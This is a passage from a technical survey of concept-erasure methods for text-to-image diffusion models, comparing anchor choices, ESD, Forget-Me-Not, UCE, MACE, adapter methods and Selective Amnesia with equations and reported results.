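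To measure side effects, Bui and colleagues chose 25 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They built each group around one class, which for dogs was the English springer, and generated 500 pictures of it with Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then chose the rest of each group from the classes that appeared most often in an image classifier's top ten predictions. The Clumber spaniel was among them for 315 of the 500 springer pictures and the Border collie for 39.

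They removed one class at a time, had the edited model draw 500 pictures of every class, and counted how often the correct class was among the classifier's five best guesses. They measured damage as the drop in this accuracy from the original model's. With an empty prompt as the anchor, removing the English springer reduced that class's accuracy to zero and clearly harmed the other dogs, but left most of the other groups almost unchanged. Removing one class could hurt a second class more than removing the second hurt the first.

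The model got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes (small structures that hold church bells) whichever concept Bui and colleagues removed. The original model had already drawn these two classes less reliably than the rest, with scores of roughly 60 to 80%. In Stable Diffusion v2.1, the fragile classes were the bell cote and the projector. Concepts that a model already draws poorly may therefore need checking even when they are unrelated to the target.

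Removing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns or nudity also had little effect on the 25 classes, except for the two fragile ones. But the classes include no people or styles, so the test could not detect the harm to other singers or painters that the local pattern predicts.

Bui and colleagues removed one class from each of five groups, using seven anchors: a synonym, two close relatives, the broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. Synonyms did the least damage but also removed the least. Unrelated concepts harmed neighbouring classes about as much as the empty prompt. Close relatives preserved the other classes best in all five groups, for example when a moving van or a school bus replaced the garbage truck.

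Replacing a target with its broader category, as Kumari and colleagues did for all their characters, worked less well. Replacing the English springer with "dog" or the French horn with "musical instrument horn" still harmed related classes, and removal was slightly weaker. Bui and colleagues report 83% for garbage truck to "truck", 91% for the French horn and 78% for cassette player to "audio device". These appear to be drops in the detection rate, which would mean that some pictures still showed the target.

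Measuring removal with a classifier makes closely related replacements look less effective than they are. A classifier that often lists "Clumber spaniel" for a picture of a springer probably also lists "springer" for a picture of a Clumber, so successfully replacing springers with Clumbers can count as a failure. The same confusion can hide damage to neighbouring concepts, since a spaniel of the wrong breed may still be counted as correct.

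### Does a distant replacement remove more?

Heng and Soh prove, under idealised assumptions, that a replacement further from the target makes pictures of the target less likely. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten concepts, changing only the type of replacement, or anchor. Anchors that overlapped with the target removed it least and did the least harm to other concepts. Distant, unrelated anchors removed more of the target but did the most harm, both to its close neighbours and to a wider pool of concepts.

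The best compromise was what they call a sibling exclusive concept. It belongs to the same parent category as the target but lacks the features that define it, as one dog breed lacks another's. They judged the compromise with the score

$$\min\left(\frac{S}{\tau},\,1\right)(1-D)$$

where $S$ is the strength of the removal, $\tau$ the strength that counts as sufficient for that concept, and $D$ the damage to other concepts. Removal beyond $\tau$ adds nothing, so the score favours anchors that remove just enough. A developer with a legal duty to remove every trace might weigh the same results differently.

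A second experiment in the same paper doesn't fit the simple rule that more distant anchors remove the target more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues removed nine objects and characters with SPEED, a method that calculates new weights directly instead of training them. After the edit, CLIP still recognised the target in 46% of pictures when the anchor was an empty prompt, in 36% with fixed, unrelated anchors such as "sky" or "ground", and in 0.5% with the siblings that their procedure chose. All three versions scored between 91 and 93% on neighbouring concepts. So, depending on the editing method, a distant anchor can leave the target in many pictures. The experiment says less about siblings versus broader categories, because "sky" is not a category that includes cats. The siblings also had help from a list of neighbours that the method was told to preserve.

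British Shorthair, a close relative, and Felidae, the cat family, both worked as anchors for Grumpy Cat, which suggests that several fairly close anchors can work. But Kumari and colleagues showed this for only one cat, mainly with sample pictures, so their conclusion that the method is "robust to the choice of anchor concepts" is stronger than this evidence supports.

The choice matters more for some targets than others. Zhang and colleagues removed 100 artists' styles, 100 celebrities and 100 objects, with seven groups of anchors each. Celebrities disappeared most reliably, while styles and objects left more traces. To find out why, they copied single cross-attention layers from the edited model into the original and measured how much each one weakened the target. For celebrities, a few layers caused most of the weakening. For styles and objects, it was spread across more layers. Broad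 concepts such as "dog" were also more sensitive to the anchor than narrow ones such as "corgi". These correlations do not show that the spread causes the sensitivity.

An empty prompt can also harm related concepts. *UnHype* (2026) compared it with suitable replacements, such as "a sports ball" for "golf ball", on the Imagenette classes. With the empty prompt, concepts related to each class had lower CLIP scores, by 0.037 for the French horn and 0.024 for the cassette player. Pictures of the target turned into odd textures and noise. The usual test on everyday captions did not show the difference.

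Some methods depend much less on what the anchor depicts. *TEA* (2026) uses anchor prompts only to mark the safe side of a boundary and never trains the target towards them. For nudity, its standard anchors name substitutes such as dresses or swimwear, but anchors made by deleting the offending word worked as well. For example, "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". Deleting the word does not always remove the concept, though, since "a woman taking a bath" still suggests nudity.

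### Letting a program choose

A developer with hundreds of requests cannot choose each anchor by hand. Heng and Soh named manual selection as a limitation of their method, and later work automates it in several ways.

Bui and colleagues search for the anchor during training. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, solves

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ \left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c^*) - \epsilon_\theta(c)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c) - \epsilon_\theta(c)\rVert^2\right]$$

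where $c^*$ is the target, $\mathcal{C}$ a list of candidate anchors, and $\theta$ the frozen original weights. (The noisy image and step number are omitted.) The inner maximum selects the anchor. The first term is large when the original model's prediction for the candidate differs from the edited model's prediction for the target, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit has disturbed the candidate, which tends to happen to neighbours. The outer minimum then trains the model to draw that anchor for the target while keeping the anchor itself intact.

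In practice the program works as follows.

1. It keeps the 100 candidates whose text embeddings are closest to the target's.
2. It gives each candidate an equal weight, so the anchor starts as a mixture of all of them. A mathematical device called Gumbel-Softmax concentrates the mixture on a few candidates and lets the program adjust the weights by gradient steps.
3. It takes one step that raises the bracketed sum by changing the mixture.
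4. It takes one step that lowers the sum by changing the model, then returns to step 3. The experiments used 1,000 rounds.

The edited and original models are identical at the start, so the second term is zero for every candidate. At that stage, only the shortlist keeps the anchor close to the target, so the choice of list matters. Bui and colleagues compared four lists for removing objects. "Removed" is the share of pictures in which the classifier's five best guesses did not include the target, and "retained" is the share in which they included a class to be kept.

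| Candidate list | Removed (%) | Retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 93.5 | 94.4 |
| 3,000 common English words | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| CLIP's vocabulary of word pieces | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| ChatGPT's list of similar objects | 41.8 | 96.5 |

ChatGPT's suggestions were too close to the concept being removed. For "church", the search selected "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and the model still drew churches. The ImageNet list may have had an advantage because the test classes also come from ImageNet, so training could have protected some of them directly. For artists' styles, a list from ChatGPT preserved other artists slightly better than common English words did, and removed the target about equally well.

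With the ImageNet list, the method removed five Imagenette classes at once in 95.7% of pictures and retained the other five in 95.6%, averaged over four such splits. Concept Ablation removed slightly more, 96.8%, but retained only 66.5%. Part of this advantage may come from the second term, which protects the anchor throughout training, rather than from a better choice of anchor. The advantage shrank with more targets. When Bui and colleagues removed all 25 of their classes at once, the ImageNet version still retained 91.8% of other concepts but removed the targets in only 65.6% of pictures. Switching to a list of common English words raised removal to 80.2% and lowered retention to 73.9%.

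The search can find anchors that a person might not think of. For nudity, it passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy", which were related to nudity but had little in common with the most sensitive body parts.

Zhang and colleagues choose the anchor before any editing, using only language models. One model proposes siblings of the target. A second estimates how strongly each candidate is linked to words associated with the target, such as "wound" and "stain" for blood. The program discards candidates with strong links, because such words can bring the target back. It then puts each remaining candidate into the target's prompts, selects the one that makes the most natural sentences, and adds the best of the others to the list of concepts to preserve. This requires no trial edits, but it relies on associations between words, and an image model may associate two things that a language model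 does not.

The procedure helped less consistently for celebrities. With SPEED, a detector recognised the removed celebrities in 12.7% of pictures, compared with 24.2% when the anchor was "a person". With MACE, another erasure method, the figures were 1.6% and 2.5%, but "a person" did slightly better when Zhang and colleagues also considered the celebrities to be kept.

*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses a written rule instead. For a style, the anchor is always "a painting". For an object, a language model names the immediate parent category or, if there is no clear one, something of the same kind that is plainly different. The anchor must be something the image model can draw clearly and must not imply the target. Preferring the parent category conflicts with Bui and colleagues' finding that a close relative protects neighbours better. Their comparison covered only one object from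 each of five groups, so the rule remains a reasonable starting point where no good relative exists.

### A procedure for a style, a person and an object

Before any training, a developer can use the original model to generate images of a candidate anchor and run a classifier on them. Bui and colleagues used such a check to find true synonyms. Their classifier identified 97.5% of the images of a "waste collection vehicle" as garbage trucks. An anchor is useless if it produces the target this often or if the model draws it badly. The choice among the remaining candidates depends on the kind of target.

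- For a style, start with "painting", which keeps the subject of the picture and does not impose another recognisable manner. If traces of the artist remain, try a clearly different style such as pop art. Avoid the name of another living artist, who may be the next to object. Test painters close to the target separately.
- For a person, use an ordinary person of similar age and the same sex. A more elaborate search may gain little, and another celebrity would only move the problem to someone else. Check people who resemble the target: after Heng and Soh removed Angelina Jolie by training all layers, pictures of Jennifer Aniston changed slightly, while those of Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan hardly did.
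- For an object, choose a close relative that nobody would mistake for it, such as a moving van for a garbage truck. Use the parent category if there is no such relative, and an empty prompt only as a last resort.

In each case the developer should compare at least two anchors on the same neighbouring concepts, since the published rankings are based on few targets and change with the editing method. The developer may also need to replace an anchor that worked at first as more requests arrive, because reusing one anchor for many edits can damage that anchor.

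### Replacing what nobody should have removed

These procedures include no check on whether the target concept should be removed. Kumari and colleagues give a fairly harmless example of misuse, a model that generates Garfield when asked for Grumpy Cat, but Heng and Soh warn that someone could use the same technique to erase historical events. A prompt for a photograph of a massacre might then produce an image of a peaceful street.

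A careful choice of anchor makes such tampering harder to notice. If the edited model produces noise, the user can tell that something is missing, but a plausible scene that fits the rest of the prompt gives them no reason to suspect a change. Anyone who has the original model can compare both models' pictures for the same prompts, but a user with access only to the edited model cannot.

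## Training without replacement images, and choosing which weights to change

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the fine-tuning method of Gandikota and colleagues, takes only the name of the concept as input and gets everything else it needs for training from the original model. Concept Ablation also needs an anchor and hundreds of pictures of it.

### Pushing predictions away from the target

ESD makes a picture less probable the more it looks like the target. In the edited model, the probability of a picture $x$ should be proportional to

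$$\frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(c^*\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $P_\theta(x)$ is the original model's probability for the picture without any prompt, $P_\theta(c^*\mid x)$ is the probability that the picture shows the target $c^*$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the removal. By Bayes' rule, $P_\theta(c^*\mid x)$ is proportional to $P_\theta(x\mid c^*)/P_\theta(x)$. The logarithm of the whole expression is therefore, up to a constant,

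$$\log P_\theta(x) - \eta\left[\log P_\theta(x\mid c^*) - \log P_\theta(x)\right]$$

A denoiser's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of such a log probability, with the sign reversed. Replacing each term by the matching noise prediction gives the value that the edited model should predict for the target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \eta\,\delta,\qquad \text{where}\quad \delta = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

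Classifier-free guidance adds the difference $\delta$ to make a picture fit the prompt. ESD subtracts it, which is why the method is also called negative guidance.

In each training step, the model being trained starts generating an image from the target's name and stops partway, which gives $x_t$. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise twice, once with the name and once with no prompt. The program combines these predictions into the value above and moves the prediction of the model being trained towards it. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 steps with one image per step. The frozen copy takes up memory, but it prevents the drift that Concept Ablation's stop-gradient shortcut allows.

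Suppose, for illustration, that a prediction has only two numbers. For a noisy picture, the original model predicts $(0.2, -0.5)$ with no prompt and $(0.5, -0.9)$ with the prompt "Van Gogh", so the name contributes $(0.3, -0.4)$. With $\eta = 1$, ESD subtracts this contribution from the prompt-free prediction and trains the model to predict $(-0.1, -0.1)$ for "Van Gogh". This target is as far from the prompt-free prediction as the old prediction was, but in the opposite direction. With $\eta = 3$, the target is $(-0.7, 0.7)$, which is twice as far from the old prediction as with $\eta = 1$. With $\eta = 0$, the target is the prompt-free prediction, $(0.2, -0.5)$, which amounts to using an empty prompt as the anchor.

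Guidance magnifies the reversal during image generation. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model would have denoised this image with $(2.45, -3.5)$, while the edited model uses $(-2.05, 2.5)$, provided that training has not changed the prompt-free prediction.

The formula fixes the direction of the change, but no prompt or picture specifies what the model should produce instead, so a developer has little control over the replacement. *All but One* (2023), which proposes a competing method, reports that ESD tends to turn the target into something unrelated and disturbs the layout of other pictures. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, also warn that ESD's unconstrained training can make the model produce arbitrary images. The loss also has no term for concepts the model should keep, a gap that *CRCE* (2025) tries to fill.

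This training can also remove only part of a concept. When Gandikota and colleagues tried to remove "church", the model sometimes left out only the crosses, and a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures, down from 73.8%. When they tried to remove "parachute", some pictures still showed parachutes, but without the ribs.

For artists' styles, ESD worked better. In one study, 13 participants saw five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. Pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar artist (3.16). After ESD the average was 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for negative prompts. A score so far below that of a similar human artist suggests that ESD moved the pictures well away from similar styles too, as expected of a method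 that pushes away from a concept. Yet ESD affected imitations of other artists less than the two alternatives did. These still scored 2.92 when ESD had removed a different artist's style, compared with 2.50 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 for negative prompts.

A higher $\eta$ removes more of the target concept but also does more damage to others. For nudity, raising it from 1 to 10 increased removal from 83% to 92%, while the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. ESD can also remove a single picture if training starts from that picture with noise added. Gandikota and colleagues removed *The Starry Night* this way and barely changed Van Gogh's style, but removing several artworks together affected other memorised ones.

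### Training the attention maps instead

Forget-Me-Not trains the model on how strongly the picture responds to the words of the prompt. The attention map of a word consists of the weights that all locations in the picture give it in a cross-attention layer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, take a reference picture of the target, add noise to it, run the denoiser with a prompt that names the target, and lower

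$$L = \sum_{a}\lVert a^{[n]}\rVert^2$$

where $a$ ranges over the attention maps of all cross-attention layers and $n$ marks the positions of the target's words. They report that 35 steps, or about 30 seconds, are enough for concepts such as Elon Musk. The method needs no replacement pictures, but unlike ESD it does need pictures of the target. If the name is missing from the model's vocabulary or describes the concept poorly, an optional first stage called textual inversion learns a text embedding from the reference pictures.

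The attention weights at each location sum to one, so reducing attention to "Elon Musk" increases attention to other parts of the prompt, and what appears instead depends on what else the user wrote. Zhang and colleagues use this to correct prompts in which one concept dominates. Once the model has forgotten that concept, the concepts it had crowded out become visible.

However, the redirected attention may still carry information about the target, because a text encoder mixes information between words and each word's vector also reflects its neighbours. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. Suppressing attention to a concept's name therefore doesn't remove everything in the prompt that points to the concept.

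*Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) needs no images, either real or generated in advance by a full denoising run. It uses distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce what another does. Here a new generator learns from the original model, while an auxiliary denoiser learns to model the generator's output at different noise levels. The original model and the auxiliary denoiser together provide the generator's training signal, through a distillation loss and a forgetting loss. The paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of small images in ten classes each. Class labels have no synonyms or misspellings, so success on them doesn't show how the method would handle freely written prompts.

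### From the text embedding to the full network

Most of these losses can train different parts of the model, and the choice of part affects which prompts the removal works for. Kumari and colleagues used their loss to compare training three parts: the text embedding, the keys and values of the cross-attention layers, and all the weights of the denoiser.

When only the text embedding was trained, misspellings such as "Van Gough" could still bring the target back. This is probably because a text encoder splits words into pieces and looks up a vector for each piece. A misspelled name contains different pieces, whose vectors the training did not change, and the denoiser still draws the target when it receives them. Changing cross-attention harmed surrounding concepts slightly more, but it withstood the misspellings because it alters how the denoiser responds to text that resembles the name.

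Deleting the name from the vocabulary has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a user can recover the concept by searching for a new embedding that produces it. Deletion can also break other names that share a word with the deleted one. For example, removing "Hillary Clinton" can break "Bill Clinton".

Gandikota and colleagues divided the denoiser differently, training only the cross-attention weights in one variant, ESD-x, and all the other weights in another, ESD-u. When they removed Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, pictures in other artists' styles also lost features of it. ESD-x mostly confined the change to prompts with his name. They therefore recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in images when the prompt doesn't mention it.

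Even ESD-x changed other styles somewhat. Gandikota and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. Across ten removed artists, the difference between pictures from the original and edited models was 0.31 to 0.47 for the removed style and 0.15 to 0.26 for other styles.

An edit to cross-attention can affect prompts that don't use the exact words from training. Gandikota and colleagues applied ESD-x to five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", and then tested prompts that named the tower. It appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited models. This is good evidence that the edit's effect depends on meaning, though the removal was only partial.

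Removing whole object classes with ESD-u had larger side effects. Across the ten Imagenette classes, average accuracy fell from 78.2 to 12.6% for the removed class, but it also fell from 78.2 to 63.2% for the other nine. Removing the French horn cut its accuracy from 99.6 to 0.4% but did the most harm to the other classes, lowering their accuracy from 75.8 to 49.4%.

Training the full network has the reach of both variants, but also their side effects. It also needs more memory, so Kumari and colleagues had to halve the batch size. They used 200 training steps for styles and characters, compared with 100 for cross-attention. Full-network training worked best only for memorised images.

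### Selecting individual weights by their gradients

A layer is a coarse unit, because it contains some weights that matter greatly to the target and others that hardly do. *SalUn* (2023) selects individual weights. It calculates the gradient of a forgetting loss $L_f$ on examples of the target, which indicates how much a small change in each weight would affect that loss, and turns the result into a mask:

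$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \left|\partial L_f/\partial\theta_i\right| \ge \gamma\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training can then change only the weights whose mask value is 1. If three weights have gradients of 0.9, −0.7 and 0.02 and the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5, the first two can change and the third keeps its original value. The gradient's sign doesn't matter because it only gives the direction to change the weight.

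The mask doesn't depend on a particular network design, and it leaves weights that have little to do with the target unchanged. But it only measures importance to the target. A weight that helps produce both Van Gogh's and Monet's styles has a large gradient for Van Gogh, so the mask selects it, and training can still damage the model's ability to imitate Monet. Preventing this requires also measuring how much each weight matters to the concepts the model should keep.

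### Adapters that leave the original weights in place

An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer trains alongside the old ones. Lyu and colleagues use the smallest possible kind, with two vectors per layer, and call it a concept-SemiPermeable Membrane (SPM). If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the adapter changes the output to

$$y = Wx + (v_{reg}^{\top}x)\,v_{sig}$$

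The first vector, $v_{reg}$, measures how strongly the input contains the pattern that the adapter has learned to detect. The layer adds the second vector, $v_{sig}$, as a correction in proportion to that measurement. If the input is orthogonal to $v_{reg}$, the measurement is zero and the layer behaves exactly as before. All the vectors for one concept add about 0.05% to the size of the model.

To train the adapter, Lyu and colleagues combine an anchor with negative guidance. For an anchor $c$ (they call it the surrogate concept), the prediction for the target moves towards

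$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\right]$$

This is ESD's formula when the anchor is an empty prompt. When $\eta = 0$, the model learns to make the same prediction for the target as for the anchor, as in Concept Ablation. With $\eta > 0$ and a non-empty anchor, the developer can name a replacement and still push the model away from the target, without training images.

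A second loss protects other concepts. The program samples text embeddings and trains the adapted model to make the same predictions for them as the original. It chooses an embedding $e$ with a probability proportional to

$$\left(1-\frac{|e\cdot c^*|}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert c^*\rVert}\right)^{\alpha}$$

so embeddings unrelated to the target come up most often. Lyu and colleagues intend this to leave synonyms free to change along with the target. It also gives the least protection to surrounding concepts, whose embeddings lie close to the target's as well.

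When a user types a prompt, a further mechanism sets the strength of each adapter from the larger of two numbers: the similarity between prompt and target in CLIP's text space, and the share of the target's word pieces that occur in the prompt. A long description that ends "in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", but it contains the whole name, so the adapter works at full strength. If a prompt misspells the name, or describes the style without naming the painter, the adapter's strength would depend mainly on the similarity.

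Developers can install several adapters at once and move them to other models derived from the same original without new training. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this is over 160 times faster than earlier methods when many derived models need the same removals. Developers can also merge a fixed adapter into the published weights by adding the matrix $v_{sig}v_{reg}^{\top}$ to $W$, which has the same effect. They can't merge the prompt-dependent version because its strength changes with every prompt, so anyone with the code can delete it, as with Safe Latent Diffusion.

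### Calculating the new weights without training

For the cross-attention layers, a developer can skip training altogether. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn text embeddings into keys and values by simple multiplication, so the desired outputs define an ordinary least-squares problem. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose the new matrix $W$ that solves

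$$\min_W\ \sum_{(c^*,c)\in E}\lVert Wc^* - W_{old}\,c\rVert^2 + \sum_{p\in P}\lVert Wp - W_{old}\,p\rVert^2$$

The set $E$ pairs each target embedding $c^*$ with its anchor $c$, for example an artist's name with "art", and $P$ lists concepts to preserve. The first sum makes the target's output match the anchor's old output, and the second keeps the preserved outputs where they were. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives the solution in one line:

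$$W = \left(\sum_{E} W_{old}\,c\,c^{*\top} + \sum_{P} W_{old}\,p\,p^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_{E} c^*c^{*\top} + \sum_{P} p\,p^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The method, UCE, applies this once to $W_K$ and once to $W_V$ in each cross-attention layer, which takes less than a minute in total. An earlier method, TIME, used the same first sum but penalised every change to the matrix equally, much like the penalty in Kumari and colleagues' failed attempt to raise the training loss. UCE instead lets the developer list the concepts to preserve.

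In a small invented example of how the two sums interact, each embedding has two numbers and the old matrix is the row $(2, 1)$, so the output for each concept is a single number.

| Concept | Embedding | Old output | Desired output | "Art" not on the list | "Art" on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (target) | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Monet (preserved) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
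| Art (anchor) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

If only Monet is on the list, the new matrix is $(1, 1)$. It gives Van Gogh and Monet exactly the desired outputs, but the output for "art" falls from 2 to 1 because "art" is not on the list. Adding it places three constraints on a matrix with two numbers, and the best compromise misses each of them by a third. Real text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the matrix can meet far more constraints, but still a limited number.

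UCE reached that limit somewhere between 100 and 500 artists. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues removed growing numbers of artists at once, preserved the rest of a list of 1,000, and tested the model on everyday captions from MS-COCO.

| Artists removed | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
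| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

These removals are simultaneous. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) find in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* that when concepts are removed one after another, damage builds up in concepts outside the preservation list.

Later variants change what the calculation works on. *Empty SPACE* (2026) looks for a sparse solution, in which the new matrices contain many zeros. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from the outputs of the cross-attention layers during denoising, on the grounds that a text embedding describes only the signal entering the denoiser, not how the denoiser uses it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists EMCID, a two-stage method that combines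 distillation with a direct calculation and handles over 1,000 changes at once.

### Combining adapters with a direct calculation

MACE combines adapters with closed-form edits to remove up to 100 concepts together. It works in three stages.

1. A least-squares edit like UCE's changes the keys and values of the words *around* the target. In a prompt about an airplane, these words should produce the keys and values that they would have if the prompt said "sky". This addresses the problem with the puppy, and it leaves the target's own keys and values alone for the moment.
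2. For each target, Stable Diffusion draws eight pictures, and a segmentation program marks where the target appears in them. Training then lowers the attention to the target's words inside the marked area. Only a low-rank adapter (LoRA) changes, which is the product of two thin matrices added to $W_K$ or $W_V$.
3. Another least-squares calculation merges all the adapters into one set of weights. For each target's text, the merged matrix should give nearly the same output as that target's own adapter, while a set of general embeddings should keep its old output.

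The second stage resembles Forget-Me-Not, except that it acts only where the target is visible. It also concentrates on later denoising steps, mostly with $t$ between 200 and 400 out of 1,000. Lu and colleagues reason that the early steps produce only a vague outline that could become any face, so editing them to remove Paul Walker could affect every celebrity called Paul. They add that focusing on later steps brings little benefit when there are few targets or their names don't overlap.

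The third stage is needed because simple ways of combining adapters fail. In a weighted average, the weights must sum to one, so each adapter has less effect as the number of targets grows. The adapters also interfere with one another. Lu and colleagues report that MACE outperformed earlier methods at removing objects, celebrities, explicit content and styles.

### Generators in which text and image share attention

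Unlike Stable Diffusion v1.4, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers that process text and image as sequences of embeddings, and they learn by flow matching (*EraseAnything++*, 2026). In flow matching, the noisy image $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, with $t$ between 0 and 1, lies on a straight line between the original image $x_0$ and the noise $\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$ along that line.

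Flow matching is the smaller obstacle. Since $\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)v$, the predicted noise can always be computed from the predicted velocity, and ESD's formula keeps the same form when velocities replace noise predictions.

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) nevertheless calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3, because the model's noise schedule adapts to the input, which disrupts the predictable denoising process that ESD requires. That objection concerns which noisy images to train on. ESD's formula still holds at any given noise level, and later work has applied it. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a method for flow-matching models that combines ESD's loss, applied to velocities, with a penalty on attention to the target's words. A second level of optimisation preserves unrelated concepts.

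Shared attention is harder to handle. Stable Diffusion v1.4 gives every cross-attention layer the same text embeddings, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ process nothing else. In a transformer with shared attention, text and image influence each other, so the word vectors change from layer to layer and depend on the image. This makes the distinction between ESD-x and ESD-u less clear, and it means a UCE-style calculation has no fixed input for the target. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) therefore limits UCE to architectures with linear cross-attention projections.

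Researchers have adapted several methods by changing different weights. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) ran ESD and Concept Ablation on FLUX by training the same parts of the network as EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX. *Mosaic* (2026) applied MACE's merging calculation to the linear weights of a transformer. It also averaged EraseAnything's adapters for several concepts equally, the kind of merging that MACE's designers had found to weaken removal. Both papers built these versions to compare with their own methods, so poor results might reflect the adaptation as much as the original idea.

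The paper on representation misdirection also reports editing only the CLIP text encoder and inserting the edited encoder into FLUX without further training. Nudity fell by nearly 50%, and the CLIP score on everyday captions stayed the same. FLUX also reads the prompt through a second text encoder, T5, which may explain why much of the nudity remained. Another text-encoder method, Diff-Q, had only a limited effect on FLUX, so transferring an edited encoder isn't reliable in general.

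Negative guidance has been extended furthest beyond diffusion models. *Obliviate* applied it to autoregressive generators, which do not predict noise. For one of them, Liquid, values of $\eta$ between 2 and 3 gave strong removal with an FID close to the original model's. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, MACE cannot be used on autoregressive generators because its adapter training relies on a diffusion model's denoising schedule. Some newer methods for flow-matching models use a different training signal. For example, *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats removal as optimising a reward.

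### Data, weights and time compared

The last column allows only a rough comparison, because the developers measured times on different hardware and some report only the number of steps.

| Method | Data needed | Weights changed | Time or training effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | Prompts and 200 to 1,000 generated anchor pictures | Usually $W_K$ and $W_V$ | About 5 minutes per concept |
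| ESD-x | Name of the target | Cross-attention | 1,000 steps, one picture each |
| ESD-u | Name of the target | All of the denoiser except cross-attention | 1,000 steps, one picture each |
| Forget-Me-Not | Pictures of the target | Denoiser, through its attention maps | About 35 steps, or 30 seconds |
| Score Forgetting Distillation | Original model only | A new generator | Training of a generator and an auxiliary denoiser |
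| SalUn | Examples of the target | Individual weights with large gradients | Depends on the forgetting loss |
| SPM | Names of target and anchor | Two new vectors per layer | One training run per concept, reusable on related models |
| MACE | Eight generated pictures per target, with masks | $W_K$ and $W_V$, through adapters | One adapter per concept, then a direct calculation |
| UCE | Names of targets, anchors and preserved concepts | $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Under a minute |

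## Selective Amnesia, which forgets by continual learning

SalUn measures how much each weight matters to the target, but not how much it matters to everything else the model draws. Selective Amnesia, which Heng and Soh presented at NeurIPS in 2023, uses that second measurement. The measurement comes from continual learning, which studies how to train a network on new tasks without losing old ones. Heng and Soh instead start with a model that can already draw both the target and everything else, and train it to forget only the target.

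The method needs none of the original training data. Unlike ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion, it doesn't depend on classifier-free guidance, so it also works on some generators that are not diffusion models.

### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns one task after another usually forgets the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), experiments in 1989 showed that even a little training on new data made simple networks forget drastically. Researchers in the 1980s had expected the forgetting to be mild, because the effects of many small weight changes on the old task might cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks if training alternates between them, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

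Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tackles the problem by making some weights harder to change than others. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss $L_B$ of the new task:

$$L(\theta') = L_B(\theta') + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta'_i - \theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after the first task, $\theta'_i$ is its current value, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The factor $F_i$, called the Fisher information, measures how much weight $i$ matters to what the network has already learned. For an image generator with weights $\theta$ it is

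$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\log p_\theta(x\mid c)\right)^2\right]$$

To estimate the Fisher value of weight $i$, a program takes pictures $x$ that the model generated for prompts $c$, computes how fast the log probability of each picture changes as the weight changes, squares that rate and averages the results. A weight that hardly affects the probability of any picture has a Fisher value near zero.

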